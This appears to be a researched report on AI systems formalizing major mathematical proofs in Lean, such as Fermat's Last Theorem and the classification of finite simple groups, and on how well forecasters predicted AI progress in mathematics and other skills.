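| Lean code | 13 million lines | 43.1 million lines |
| AI agents | dozens | dozens |
| Human direction | occasional remarks on priorities | a team directed the agents |

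The Fermat run lasted from August 7 to August 17. Anthropic used an internal general-purpose model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, and the run produced about six billion tokens of output. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calculates that this would cost $300,000 at Fable 5.1's public price. Buzzard wondered whether the company had spent more than his £1 million.

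People contributed very little mathematics during the run. They wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and sometimes commented on priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish Mazur's theorem soon. But the agents followed a published exposition of Wiles's argument, built on Mathlib, and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and an earlier one.

The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic then switched to Prove2Me, a platform for dividing up formal proofs. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind it, describes a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent could look up which statements still needed proofs, pick one, and prove it assuming the statements below it, while other agents proved those. A plain-language description of each statement helped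 the agents find and reuse earlier work.

Before an agent worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true. One false statement could waste the effort of every agent that relied on it. On the last day, a reviewing agent approved a false lemma, and another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the reviewer had reasoned about but not calculated.

The agents also wrote the missing definitions. On the fifth day they finished the case of Mazur's theorem needed for Fermat's Last Theorem. This meets much of Buzzard's first challenge, but it does not prove Mazur's theorem in full. In April Buzzard had correctly identified what was missing but overestimated how long AI would need to supply it.

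Claude also underestimated its own speed. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, on the morning of the fifth day the agents still estimated in their shared plan that the rest of Mazur's argument would take one to three weeks. They finished it that evening. On the tenth day, an agent finished a step that another had expected to take weeks. It took two hours and 16 minutes, partly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part in another form.

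### The classification in 24 days

A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Mathematicians can break every finite group into simple groups, much as a chemist breaks a molecule into atoms. The classification sorts every finite simple group into three infinite families and 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, in more than 500 articles.

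Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes engineers and mathematicians directing swarms of dozens of agents. People seem to have been more closely involved than in the Fermat run. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors and reproduces the initial plan the team gave the agents. The finished code draws on 715 papers and books.

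The published proof needed repair as well as translation, because part of it was wrong. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) counts 34 major logical discrepancies in the literature. The most serious was in a 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, on which the classification depends. The proof relied on a general claim that fails for the simple group PSL₂(49). Axiom worked with two specialists, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, to close the gap with a new theorem based on Solomon's work from the 1970s. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) says the theorem is true even though the 1986 proof was wrong.

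A human referee can accept a plausible step and move on, as referees evidently did in 1986, but the Axiom team had to find a valid argument before it could finish. The classification is therefore stronger evidence of AI's ability than its length alone suggests, although the specialists' help makes it harder to tell how much of the repair AI did.

### What the checkers guarantee

Lean's acceptance carries the same guarantee for Fermat as for the Riemann hypothesis, but Anthropic also had to check the Fermat proof for circular reasoning. Prove2Me checks each proof separately and assumes the statements that proof depends on, so two statements could in principle rely on each other and both appear proved. The team planned to recompile the whole tree outside the platform to confirm that it contained no circular dependencies. The final version uses only Lean's three standard axioms and passed checks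 by two independent programs, one of which also confirmed that the proof's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem matches Mathlib's.

Buzzard compiled the code himself and checked it for cheating. He asked an AI agent to flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, and inspected the roughly 100 lines it returned. They only defined a shortcut for writing proofs. He concluded that cheating was extremely unlikely.

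He does not trust all AI-written Lean code this much. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, he explains that such code is an important signal only after some tests, and that nobody had yet run those tests systematically on OpenAI's October release.

The statement of the classification takes more work to check than Fermat's, because it depends on definitions of all the groups in the list. In *The state of finite simple groups* (Wu 2024), a discussion among Lean users, Mario Carneiro recalled definitions that were technically correct but unhelpful, such as "the simple group with this very large number of elements". A reader who wants to know what Axiom proved has to look at how its code defines each family and each of the 26 exceptions. Cureton and colleagues report that Lean's kernel checked every logical step, but the kernel does not check whether the definitions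 describe the intended groups.

### How early were the two proofs?

The best available forecasts come from a Manifold market on which theorems would have Lean proofs by the end of 2028. In May 2025, traders in *Which theorems will be formally proven in Lean* gave Fermat's Last Theorem a 34% chance. The probability had risen to 78% by October, but in April 2026 it was 63% in *Which theorems will be officially formally proven in Lean*. The classification of finite simple groups stood at 24%.

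If the chance of success was the same every month, the April prices imply these dates and probabilities:

| | Implied median date | Chance of arriving as early as it did | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat | early 2028 | about 11% | about 3 bits |
| Classification | about 2033 | about 5% | about 4 bits |

On this reading, Fermat came about a year and a half early and the classification more than six years early. Both were less surprising than the Riemann hypothesis, at roughly 7 bits by a similar calculation. The assumption is crude, since traders who expected AI to keep improving would have put more probability on later months, making the early dates more surprising. The market also had only 22 traders in April 2026.

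Its rules leave some doubt about the official outcome too. A proof outside Lean's main library counts only if the Lean community has merged or accepted it, and the rules don't specify who decides whether this has happened.

Another market is almost useless as a forecast of the event. Manifold's *Will Fermat's last theorem proof be completely formalized in Lean in 2026?* stood at 9% in May 2026, an apparently large error, but its rules required the proof to enter Mathlib by the end of the year. Buzzard had explained in the comments that a complete proof would almost certainly exist outside Mathlib first, and the creator kept the rule to avoid harming people who had already bet.

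Buzzard was right about that. Anthropic says its code is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept, and the library's human reviewers already had a backlog of about 600 active submissions. A trader who bought "No" will probably win, even if she expected AI to formalize Fermat within months.

A third market, Manifold's *Will we have a formalized proof of the Modularity theorem by 2029-05-01?*, is still open. In October 2025, its traders put the chance at 74%. The theorem links certain cubic equations to highly symmetric functions. Wiles needed only a special case of it, and Claude formalized only what Fermat's Last Theorem required, so the Fermat proof doesn't settle this question.

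The most successful forecast was informal. In the Lean users' discussion of November 2024, Buzzard suggested making the classification a standard challenge for AI. He thought the proof was hopelessly long for people but that its arguments were much more elementary than those for Fermat's Last Theorem. He wrote that he would not be surprised if AI could do a decent job of the classification "soon", and AI finished it less than two years later.

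He gave no probability or deadline, so the forecast can't be scored in bits. His reasoning also suggested that AI would find the classification easier than Fermat, but Claude finished Fermat ten weeks before Axiom published the classification. Different teams did the two jobs, so the order is weak evidence of which was easier. Still, his definitions problem delayed AI much less than he had expected.

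### Proofs about software

A proof about a program shows that it has some property on every input the proof covers. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a project to write such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic worked with a partner company, Theorem, and had Claude write machine-checkable proofs of the libraries' security properties.

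One of the libraries is for RISC-V chips, which use an open processor design. Claude proved that test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A memory error happens when a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, and attackers often exploit such errors. The guarantee has several limits:

- It covers the test programs, so a program that uses the library differently may need another proof.
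- The test programs are single-threaded, meaning that they do one thing at a time. Many real programs do several at once, which can cause errors of its own.
- An input larger than the limit could still cause a crash.
- A program can avoid memory errors and still give the wrong answer.

In some cases Claude first found and patched bugs, so the proof applies to the repaired code, not to older copies people may still be running.

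Anthropic compares the project with seL4, a small operating system kernel that took 20 person-years to verify. A kernel is the core program that controls a computer's hardware and keeps other programs apart. The comparison gives a good idea of how much work proofs about software used to take, but dividing 20 years by the time Claude spent on one library wouldn't measure the speedup. The seL4 team proved that the kernel's code does what its specification says, which is a much stronger result than the absence of memory errors up to a certain input size.

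Microsoft is doing similar work. According to a timeline published by Lean, it reported in July 2026 on formally verifying cryptographic algorithms in SymCrypt, the library it uses in its own products.

AI's skill at machine-checked proof had surprised specialists even before 2026. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the software verification company Galois, called Claude Code's ability to write formal proofs "very surprising", although Claude Code still needed a person to manage the work. The writer's surprise shows that he had expected less, but not when he had expected AI to reach this level.

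No well-known forecast gave a date for verifying libraries on this scale, so the project can't count as early. The nearest dated question, from Marcus's 2022 list, is whether AI in 2029 will be able to write at least 10,000 lines of reasonably bug-free code from an ordinary description. Manifold's traders gave that an 80% chance. But that is a different skill, because an AI could succeed without proving anything about the code, and the 123 proofs concern libraries that already existed.

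## Do forecasts of AI mathematics always err on the slow side, and why?

Forecasts of AI mathematics don't always err on the slow side. Two founders of AI research were about thirty years too optimistic about computers proving theorems, and several forecasts for 2025 were too high. Since 2021, forecasters have underestimated progress more often than they have overestimated it, but this pattern looks stronger than it is in lists of surprises, which leave out milestones that AI hasn't reached. Much of the remaining error comes from new methods that forecasters didn't foresee, and from the assumption that what is hard for people is also hard for machines.

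### Simon and Newell's ten-year prediction

In November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a talk he had written with Allen Newell, another AI pioneer, and they published it in early 1958. They predicted that within ten years a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". They also expected a computer to be world chess champion by then, and another to write music that critics admired. They thought most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

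Their main evidence was the Logic Theorist, a program they had built with J. C. Shaw that used rules of thumb to search for proofs. It had proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a founding work of modern logic. In a passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), Simon and Newell warned that successful programs of this kind were "still very few". But in 1958 they wrote that their goals required "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs.

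The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reviewed their progress in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), two years before the deadline. He reported that another program had proved all 52 theorems in less than five minutes without any rules of thumb. The Logic Theorist's success was therefore weaker evidence of general ability than it had seemed.

Enthusiasts had also praised a geometry program for a supposedly new proof that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. One reviewer wrote that the greatest mathematicians had missed this proof for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus traced it to Pappus, who lived around AD 300. The program's author, Herbert Gelernter, had written in 1960 that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years. That deadline had also passed, and Dreyfus considered the prediction totally discredited.

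The nearest thing to a success by 1968 was an accident. In 1966, someone guiding a program called SAM through the proof of a known theorem noticed that an equation it had derived answered a related open question. Beeson writes in *The Mechanization of Mathematics* that this is widely regarded as the first new result found with help from an automated prover. Because a person had to notice it, it falls well short of a computer discovering and proving an important theorem.

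Beeson doesn't count the four-color theorem of 1976 either, because mathematicians had reduced the problem to 1,476 cases and the computer only checked them. In his view the prediction came true in December 1996, when a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, that three short equations are enough to define Boolean algebra (the algebra of "and", "or" and "not"). The program ran for eight days and produced a fifteen-line proof. The logician Alfred Tarski had worked on the problem without success.

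On this reading, Simon and Newell's forecast was 29 years too early. Terence Tao's reported date of 2050 for the Riemann hypothesis was 24 years too late, so the largest error in either direction may well be Simon and Newell's optimistic one.

Simon and Newell never defined "important", and someone could argue that the Robbins conjecture doesn't qualify. In 1958, the mathematician Richard Bellman made a similar complaint about the rest of the talk. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote him calling it "irresponsible" to describe machines as thinking, learning and creating without carefully defining those words.

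In a 1998 email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again. By then IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, also about thirty years late. Simon had a point about what computers could eventually do, but both predictions missed the deadline he had given.

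The long wait gave later forecasters reason to be cautious. In the early 2000s, Beeson put the number of theorems first proved by a computer at under 100. He thought a 500-page computer proof of a famous open question was "not imminent".

### Recent forecasts that were too high

Some forecasters were still too optimistic in 2025. The traders and the Epoch AI researcher expected FrontierMath scores above 50%, and a participant on Manifold based hopes of a high score on "a vague intuition" about a possible OpenAI model.

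*2025 in AI predictions* collects public predictions by the date they came due and grades them, including the failures. One user on X predicted a score of 75% by the end of the year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions that includes mathematics, but the best score was 37.2%. People rarely cite predictions like this as evidence that AI is slower than expected, so they are easy to forget.

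### Do people only remember the surprises?

The 2023 results of Jacob Steinhardt's forecasting contest only partly support the usual impression that AI progresses faster than experts expect. His *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that on MATH, his own forecast and the Metaculus crowd's were slightly too high, and the result fell within the Hypermind forecasters' range. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Steinhardt's forecast was a little too low and the Hypermind forecasters' was far too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) nonetheless says that forecasters in the contest underestimated progress again in 2023, and cites this as part of its evidence that AI has "consistently surprised experts for over a decade".

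*The AI Risk Spectrum* also cites the jump in the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 25%. That shows fast progress, but it is a forecast error only if somebody had predicted less. He recalls a feeling at the launch that the problems would be safe for years and that AI would not exceed 5%. Soon afterwards, the median written forecast in the AI Digest survey was 40% for the end of 2025, which was almost exactly right. Steinhardt noticed a similar difference between experts' hallway remarks, which had been much too pessimistic, and the forecasts they registered for a chance to win a little money.

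Even well-calibrated forecasts can look too slow if people count only the milestones that have arrived. Suppose forecasters correctly put the median arrival date for each of 100 unrelated milestones ten years away, and each milestone that hasn't arrived has the same chance of arriving every month. After two years about 13 will have arrived, since 1 − 0.5^(2/10) is about 0.13. All 13 will be at least eight years ahead of their median dates. None of the others can be late yet, because their median dates haven't passed. Someone who looks only at the 13 will wrongly conclude that forecasters are always too slow.

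The Riemann hypothesis is one such case. Metaculus's central estimate was 2035, so any proof in 2026 was bound to be early. But this can't explain every forecast that was too slow, because forecasters also underestimated MATH scores for 2022 and FrontierMath Tier 4 scores for 2026, and those forecasts had fixed dates.

A fair sample would start with forecasts and follow them to their outcomes. A researcher could take every question about AI mathematics that opened on Metaculus and Manifold between 2021 and 2023, and score those whose deadlines have passed, including the many where the event didn't happen. For questions that are still open, she could score the probability forecasters gave to the event happening in each year that has passed. She would need to use forecasts from a chosen date, since a forecast made the week before the deadline is usually much better. She should also count questions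 that depend on the same advance as one piece of evidence, or close to it.

### What studies of bias have found

The closest thing to such a sample covers AI in general. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyzed 111 questions that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019, of which 69 had clear answers by June 2023. For each question, Prieto worked out where the true value fell in the crowd's distribution. If a crowd is unbiased, the true values should be spread evenly across its percentiles, with as many below the 20th as above the 80th.

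Across all 69 questions, the results were consistent with no bias. But the crowd underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of papers on particular topics. An earlier set of 34 questions also showed no overall bias, and a 2021 analysis of 64 questions found weak signs that forecasters expected too much progress. Prieto doubted that some of the computing questions had much to do with AI, since they concerned supercomputers used mainly for simulations.

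Most mathematics forecasts are about test scores and contests, so Prieto's benchmark result is the relevant one, and it points to underestimation. However, most of his questions came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT, so they show a bias before olympiad gold but not how large it has been since.

Newer studies, like the Forecasting Research Institute's review of the XPT, also find errors in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes the AI Digest survey of 421 people. Of the median forecasts for five benchmarks, including FrontierMath, two were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. But these forecasters were unusual, since half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts.

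AI models make slow forecasts as well. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) compared the dates that models predicted for scientific advances with the actual dates. On average, every model predicted dates that were too late, with median errors from four months for LLaMA 3.3 to over two years for GPT-4o. Claude's 0.05% probability for an imminent proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits this pattern. But the comparison can only include advances that have happened, so it misses any that a model wrongly expected by now. The two-year figure may therefore overstate how slow the models' forecasts are in general.

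Better studies will be hard with the existing data. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as a forecast of AI milestones and became an audit of the evidence. It found that new versions of benchmarks didn't keep the same scale, testing conditions changed, and many data points came from a few sources. FrontierMath has had all of these problems.

### Opinions, trends and old forecasts

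One proposed cause of forecasts that err on the slow side is that people rely on opinion when they could extend a trend. In the XPT, individual forecasters did worse than a rule that extended the current trend. Pooling their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still no evidence that the pooled forecasts beat the rule.

This is weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because the 38 questions also covered energy and weapons. The rule did well partly because many of the quantities changed slowly. Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks in the AI Digest survey, is a better case. The median forecast was 62%, and the best score was 82%. Epoch AI read the forecasters' reasons and found that some had argued that the tasks looked hard, without considering the trend.

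Forecasts that extrapolate trends can also be too slow. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts scores from many benchmarks on a common scale, on which the best models have been improving by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A forecast made by extending that trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated later progress. Relying more on trends would probably have reduced forecasters' errors but not eliminated them.

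For many mathematics milestones, forecasters had no trend to extrapolate. According to *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025), no AI system could earn a single point at the IMO in 2023, a year before the silver medal. Christiano and Yudkowsky had no AI scores from the IMO at all when they made their forecasts in 2021. Progress on the Riemann hypothesis was never scored, and it was hard to judge how far the partial results were from a full proof.

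A lack of data makes forecasts less accurate, but it doesn't bias them in one direction. Simon and Newell had only a handful of working programs to reason from, and their forecasts were far too optimistic.

Old forecasts have a similar effect, as with Metaculus's date for the Riemann hypothesis. Steinhardt suspects that some XPT superforecasters ran out of time in the first round, which would help explain why they didn't account for Minerva in their MATH forecasts. Hypermind showed the current score next to each question, and a participant in both the XPT and the Hypermind contest thought this pulled uninformed forecasters toward that score.

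Forecasts of any AI skill can miss recent evidence. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel forecast how long a software task AI could complete by the end of 2026. The research group METR published a new measurement near the end of the survey, too late for anyone who had already answered to use it. If AI had been disappointing in these years, old forecasts would have made crowds look too optimistic instead.

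### Money tied up for years

Long-running prediction markets tie up traders' money, which might keep traders from correcting a price. But for unlikely events, this tends to make prices too high rather than too low.

Suppose a contract costs 10 cents and pays a dollar if AI proves a certain theorem within nine years. If the true chance is 20%, a buyer will on average double her money, a return of about 8% a year. If the true chance is 1%, a bet against the theorem costs 90 cents and pays back 99 cents on average, a return of about 1% a year. Few people would tie up money for nine years to earn that, so the price may stay at 10 cents. A reader who takes that price to mean a 10% chance will then expect the proof too soon.

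Traders' reluctance to lock up money for years is a poor explanation for slow forecasts of AI mathematics. In 2022, the Manifold trader who bet down the probability of olympiad gold complained that the position would mostly lock up play money for years. Without that drawback, the trader might have pushed the price even lower, further from what happened. Metaculus forecasters stake nothing, yet the site's Riemann date was nine years late.

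### Judging machines by what people find hard

A more convincing cause is that forecasters judge how hard a problem will be for machines by how hard it is for people. This is an easy habit to fall into in mathematics because contests, degrees and prizes already rank problems by human difficulty. The MATH benchmark, which includes many routine calculations, looked much harder for AI in 2021 than it was.

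The Robbins conjecture is an older example. Tarski could not prove it, but it was well suited to a program because the proof required only lengthy manipulation of three equations and no knowledge of what they meant. Daniel Litt's bet is a recent example, because models' breadth of knowledge made up for the human skills they lacked.

The same habit that makes forecasters underestimate machines on calculations that tire people can also make them expect machines to match people's effortless judgments too soon. In 1957 proving theorems in logic looked like a sign of high intelligence, since few people could do it, and Simon and Newell expected other human abilities to follow soon. They didn't, because a program could prove those theorems by methods that were of little use for anything else. In 2025, even the models that reached olympiad gold seemed to lack the contestants' spatial sense.

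Other fields have this problem too, as the history of computer chess shows. It is worse in mathematics because the human rankings are so detailed that they look like measurements.

### New methods and new obstacles

Forecasts can miss a change of method, such as the one behind OpenAI's reasoning model o3. People who answered AI Digest's survey before o3's FrontierMath score came out could have allowed for that change only by expecting an improvement they couldn't yet describe. Steinhardt missed one improvement in his own forecast for 2023 and concluded that forecasters should leave room for "other" causes.

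Dreyfus made a much larger error of this kind. He saw correctly that the programs of 1965 were running into trouble, but he judged the potential of digital computers by those programs and wrote that computers might be near their limit. *AI prediction case study 2* faults him for not foreseeing that researchers would develop new methods to overcome the problems he had described.

Simon and Newell made the opposite mistake and left no room for new obstacles, which tends to make a forecast too fast. Dreyfus quotes the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel on the same mistake in machine translation, where early success had convinced researchers that a working system was close. They had solved many problems, but only the simplest ones, and the few that remained were very hard. Leaving out unknown improvements tends to make a forecast too slow, and in mathematics since 2021 those improvements have mattered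 more than the obstacles.

These omissions can affect forecasts of any AI skill, but they affected the olympiad forecasts more than most because the method changed twice in a few years, from special-purpose provers to language models and then to models that reason at length.

### Companies that aim at the milestone

A milestone can also arrive early because a forecast or contest has made it famous. According to He, Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in direct response to the 2024 silver medal. Prominent mathematicians have since left universities for AI companies, where they can work on such targets full-time. A forecaster who assumes ordinary effort will then predict too late a date.

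But many forecasters know this and allow for it, sometimes too much. In AI Digest's survey, some expected rapid progress on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, because companies advertise their scores on it and have staff whose job is to raise them. The median forecast was 88%, but the best score was 80.9%. On Cybench, a hacking benchmark, some assumed that companies would avoid publishing high scores because these would attract scrutiny, and the median forecast was too low.

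Companies can also lose interest once they have reached a target. In October 2025, *The Shape of Math To Come* suggested that leading AI systems would not compete at the 2026 IMO because the contest would be trivially easy for them. Several systems earned perfect scores, so the forecast was right about ability. Whether it was right about who would compete depends on whether Xiaohongshu's and Huawei's entries count as leading systems.

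Mathematical milestones are unusually easy for companies to target because a program can check a formal proof. If each attempt at a problem has an independent 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one proof, and nobody needs to read the failed ones. A forecaster who pictures one mathematician working on one proof will overlook the effect of repeated attempts.

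Programming and hacking share part of mathematics' advantage, since a program can often test whether code runs or an attack works. But a new drug or a management decision may take years to judge, so a company can't make a hundred attempts and keep the one that succeeds.

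## When the same people forecast mathematics and other skills, which surprised them more?

No single skill surprised every group of forecasters most. AI winning gold at the mathematics Olympiad surprised the XPT's participants more than its results on tests of knowledge and reading did. But in AI Digest's survey for 2025, the median FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, while AI beat the forecasts for hacking and for using a computer. In a 2022 bet that also covered physical skills, AI reached both mathematics milestones by the 2026 deadline and probably neither of the physical ones.

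Comparing forecasts by the same people matters because forecasters differ so much. If one group underestimates AI progress in mathematics and another overestimates it in robotics, the difference may come from the groups rather than the skills. The date also matters, because a forecast made the month after an important new model comes out is easier to get right than one made the month before.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

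*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people took part in the survey, which was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. All questions were optional. Epoch AI reports that 73% of respondents said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, but four in five of those had five years or less. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that machines able to outperform people at every task would lead to something as bad as human extinction. One might expect people with these views to overestimate progress.

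They forecast the best scores at the end of 2025 on FrontierMath and four benchmarks outside mathematics:

- RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning problems, such as making a program run faster. The starting code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1, so a better solution can score above 1.
- SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems.
- Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. The fastest human teams needed between two minutes and 25 hours for each.
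- OSWorld has simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document.

A 20-point gain may be much harder on one benchmark than on another. A rough way to compare gains is to divide the actual gain by the gain that the median forecast implied. On OSWorld, for example, the best score at the start was 24.5% and the median forecast was 60%, a gain of 35.5 points. The actual gain was 48.1 points, or 135% of the forecast gain.

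| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain | 80% ranges that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% | 85.8% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% | 86.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% | 76.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% | 87.0% |

The last column covers respondents who gave a range that they thought 80% likely to contain the result. Over the five benchmarks, 557 of the 684 ranges (81%) contained it. That is close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasters, but all the ranges for a benchmark are checked against a single result, so these are closer to five tests than to 684. The OSWorld figure may be too high, because the appendix that lists the ranges still gives a result of 66.3%, which Epoch AI later corrected to 72.6%.

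Some of the error on Cybench came from the survey. Its organizers did not know that a US government institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1, so they told respondents that the best score was 35%. If respondents had started from 45% and expected the same 27-point gain, they would have forecast 72%, halving the error.

Forecasters who were cautious about OSWorld thought its tasks needed visual skills that language models lacked, but a model can do much of the work without looking at the screen. Computer science students completed 72.4% of the tasks, and AI's reported score had caught up with theirs by the end of 2025. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of the tasks that July, so scores from the start and end of the year are hard to compare.

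The RE-Bench result was for Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems. Epoch AI thinks other models might have scored higher, in which case the forecast was too low. Some respondents forecast scores above the theoretical maximum of about 1.8.

AI did clearly worse than the median forecast on only one of the five benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI found no good explanation for this. Probably only 5% to 10% of the problems are faulty, and the models it has tested have together solved 87% of all the problems at least once.

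### The week that changed the mathematics forecasts

In this table, mathematics looks like one of the least surprising skills. But the forecasters did not all have the same information, because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. Of the 413 people on the final leaderboard, 138 answered before the announcement and 275 after it, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

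The organizers put o3's FrontierMath score at 24%, above the early respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025, so those respondents expected a gain of less than 22 points over the year. The actual gain was 38.7 points, more than 1.75 times what they expected. Mathematics therefore surprised them about as much as hacking, measured by Cybench, surprised the respondents as a whole. The early respondents' Cybench error may also have been larger than the full group's, since forecasts generally rose after o3.

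Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third in the survey, also overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark, including those for software, but underestimated it on FrontierMath. She registered her forecasts on December 13, about a week before o3 was announced. The crowd as a whole was almost exactly right about mathematics.

The extra information seems to have helped later respondents place higher on the leaderboard. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, came eighth among the early respondents but 41st overall. Of the 40 people ahead of him, 33 had answered after the announcement.

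Respondents who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the others did, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The others were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Risk levels, revenue and public concern

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The company rated four kinds of risk as low, medium, high or critical, before counting any safeguards.

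| Risk | Rise in rating | Median probability | Outcome | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Happened | 0.6 bits |
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Happened | 0.7 bits |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Happened | 1.7 bits |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category | |

The ratings for autonomy and cybersecurity rose within the first few months of 2025. The respondents had thought both increases more likely than not, but they were wrong about chemical and biological weapons. A model could earn a "high" rating either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving someone with basic training enough help to create a known one. Many forecasters argued that developing a truly new threat was too hard for AI. Epoch AI thinks they were right about that, but they overlooked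 how much a model could help a beginner.

This outcome is less clear-cut than a test score. OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and in May Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the question about weapons unresolved. They later ruled that the rise had happened. Epoch AI writes that GPT-5.2 seems to have met the original standard for help to beginners. A forecaster therefore had to predict the skill, how OpenAI would assess it, and how the organizers would handle the change of rating system.

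Revenue surprised the respondents more than any benchmark did. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 57.7% of respondents' 80% ranges contained the actual figure, the lowest share in the survey.

As with Cybench, the survey gave respondents a starting figure that was too low: $4.7 billion, based partly on numbers from August 2024. The correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

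They made the opposite mistake about public opinion. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. Some of the people with the highest forecasts had expected job losses and safety fears to cause a sudden rise in concern.

### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated the survey in January 2026, asking about benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and uplift (how much AI helps people with their work). The forecasts run to December 31, so nobody can score them fully yet.

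Manifold runs markets on some of the same questions, which suggest what people expected early in the year. One market, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, concerns the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. The traders' median was between 3.5 and 4 months. One trader calculated that the time horizon had recently been doubling every 3.7 months, so traders expected roughly the same pace to continue. At that rate, the time horizon grows about ninefold in a year.

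Another market, Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, is about an index that combines 37 benchmarks into a single score. The median forecast was between 170 and 175. The best score at the start of the year was 154, and it had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so these traders expected progress to speed up slightly.

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 allow a better comparison of skills, because she chose tasks in five fields at the same time and gave the tasks within each group the same probability. She was about 80% confident that AI would be able to do any given task in the middle column by the end of the year, and equally confident that it would not be able to do any given task in the right column.

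| Field | Probably possible by the end of 2026 | Probably still impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Win as often as a top player at Slay the Spire 2, a new game |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Organize a wedding for 100 guests |
| Video | Make a fairly coherent four-minute video from a one-paragraph prompt | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry |
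| Designing games | Make a simple visual novel with two hours of play | Make an excellent text adventure with ten hours of play |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 IMO | Write a paper from scratch that a top journal could publish |

The first mathematics forecast came true in July, when AI systems earned perfect scores at the IMO. By then the second was in doubt. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), which scores the ten forecasts five months early, Cotra says that as AI solved dozens of obscure problems, she decided her prediction about journal papers had clearly failed, but found the matter more ambiguous when she looked more closely. OpenAI's October release has since strengthened the case that the prediction failed. If AI can write such a paper, the surprisal is log2(1/0.2), about 2.3 bits.

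Her forecast for software looked wrong even sooner. In mid-January she expected the longest time horizon, at a 50% success rate, to reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The record was then 4 hours and 49 minutes, so she was assuming it would double roughly every five months. By early March, she already thought 24 hours was clearly too low. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) likewise found that AI had improved at agentic coding faster than its forecasters expected.

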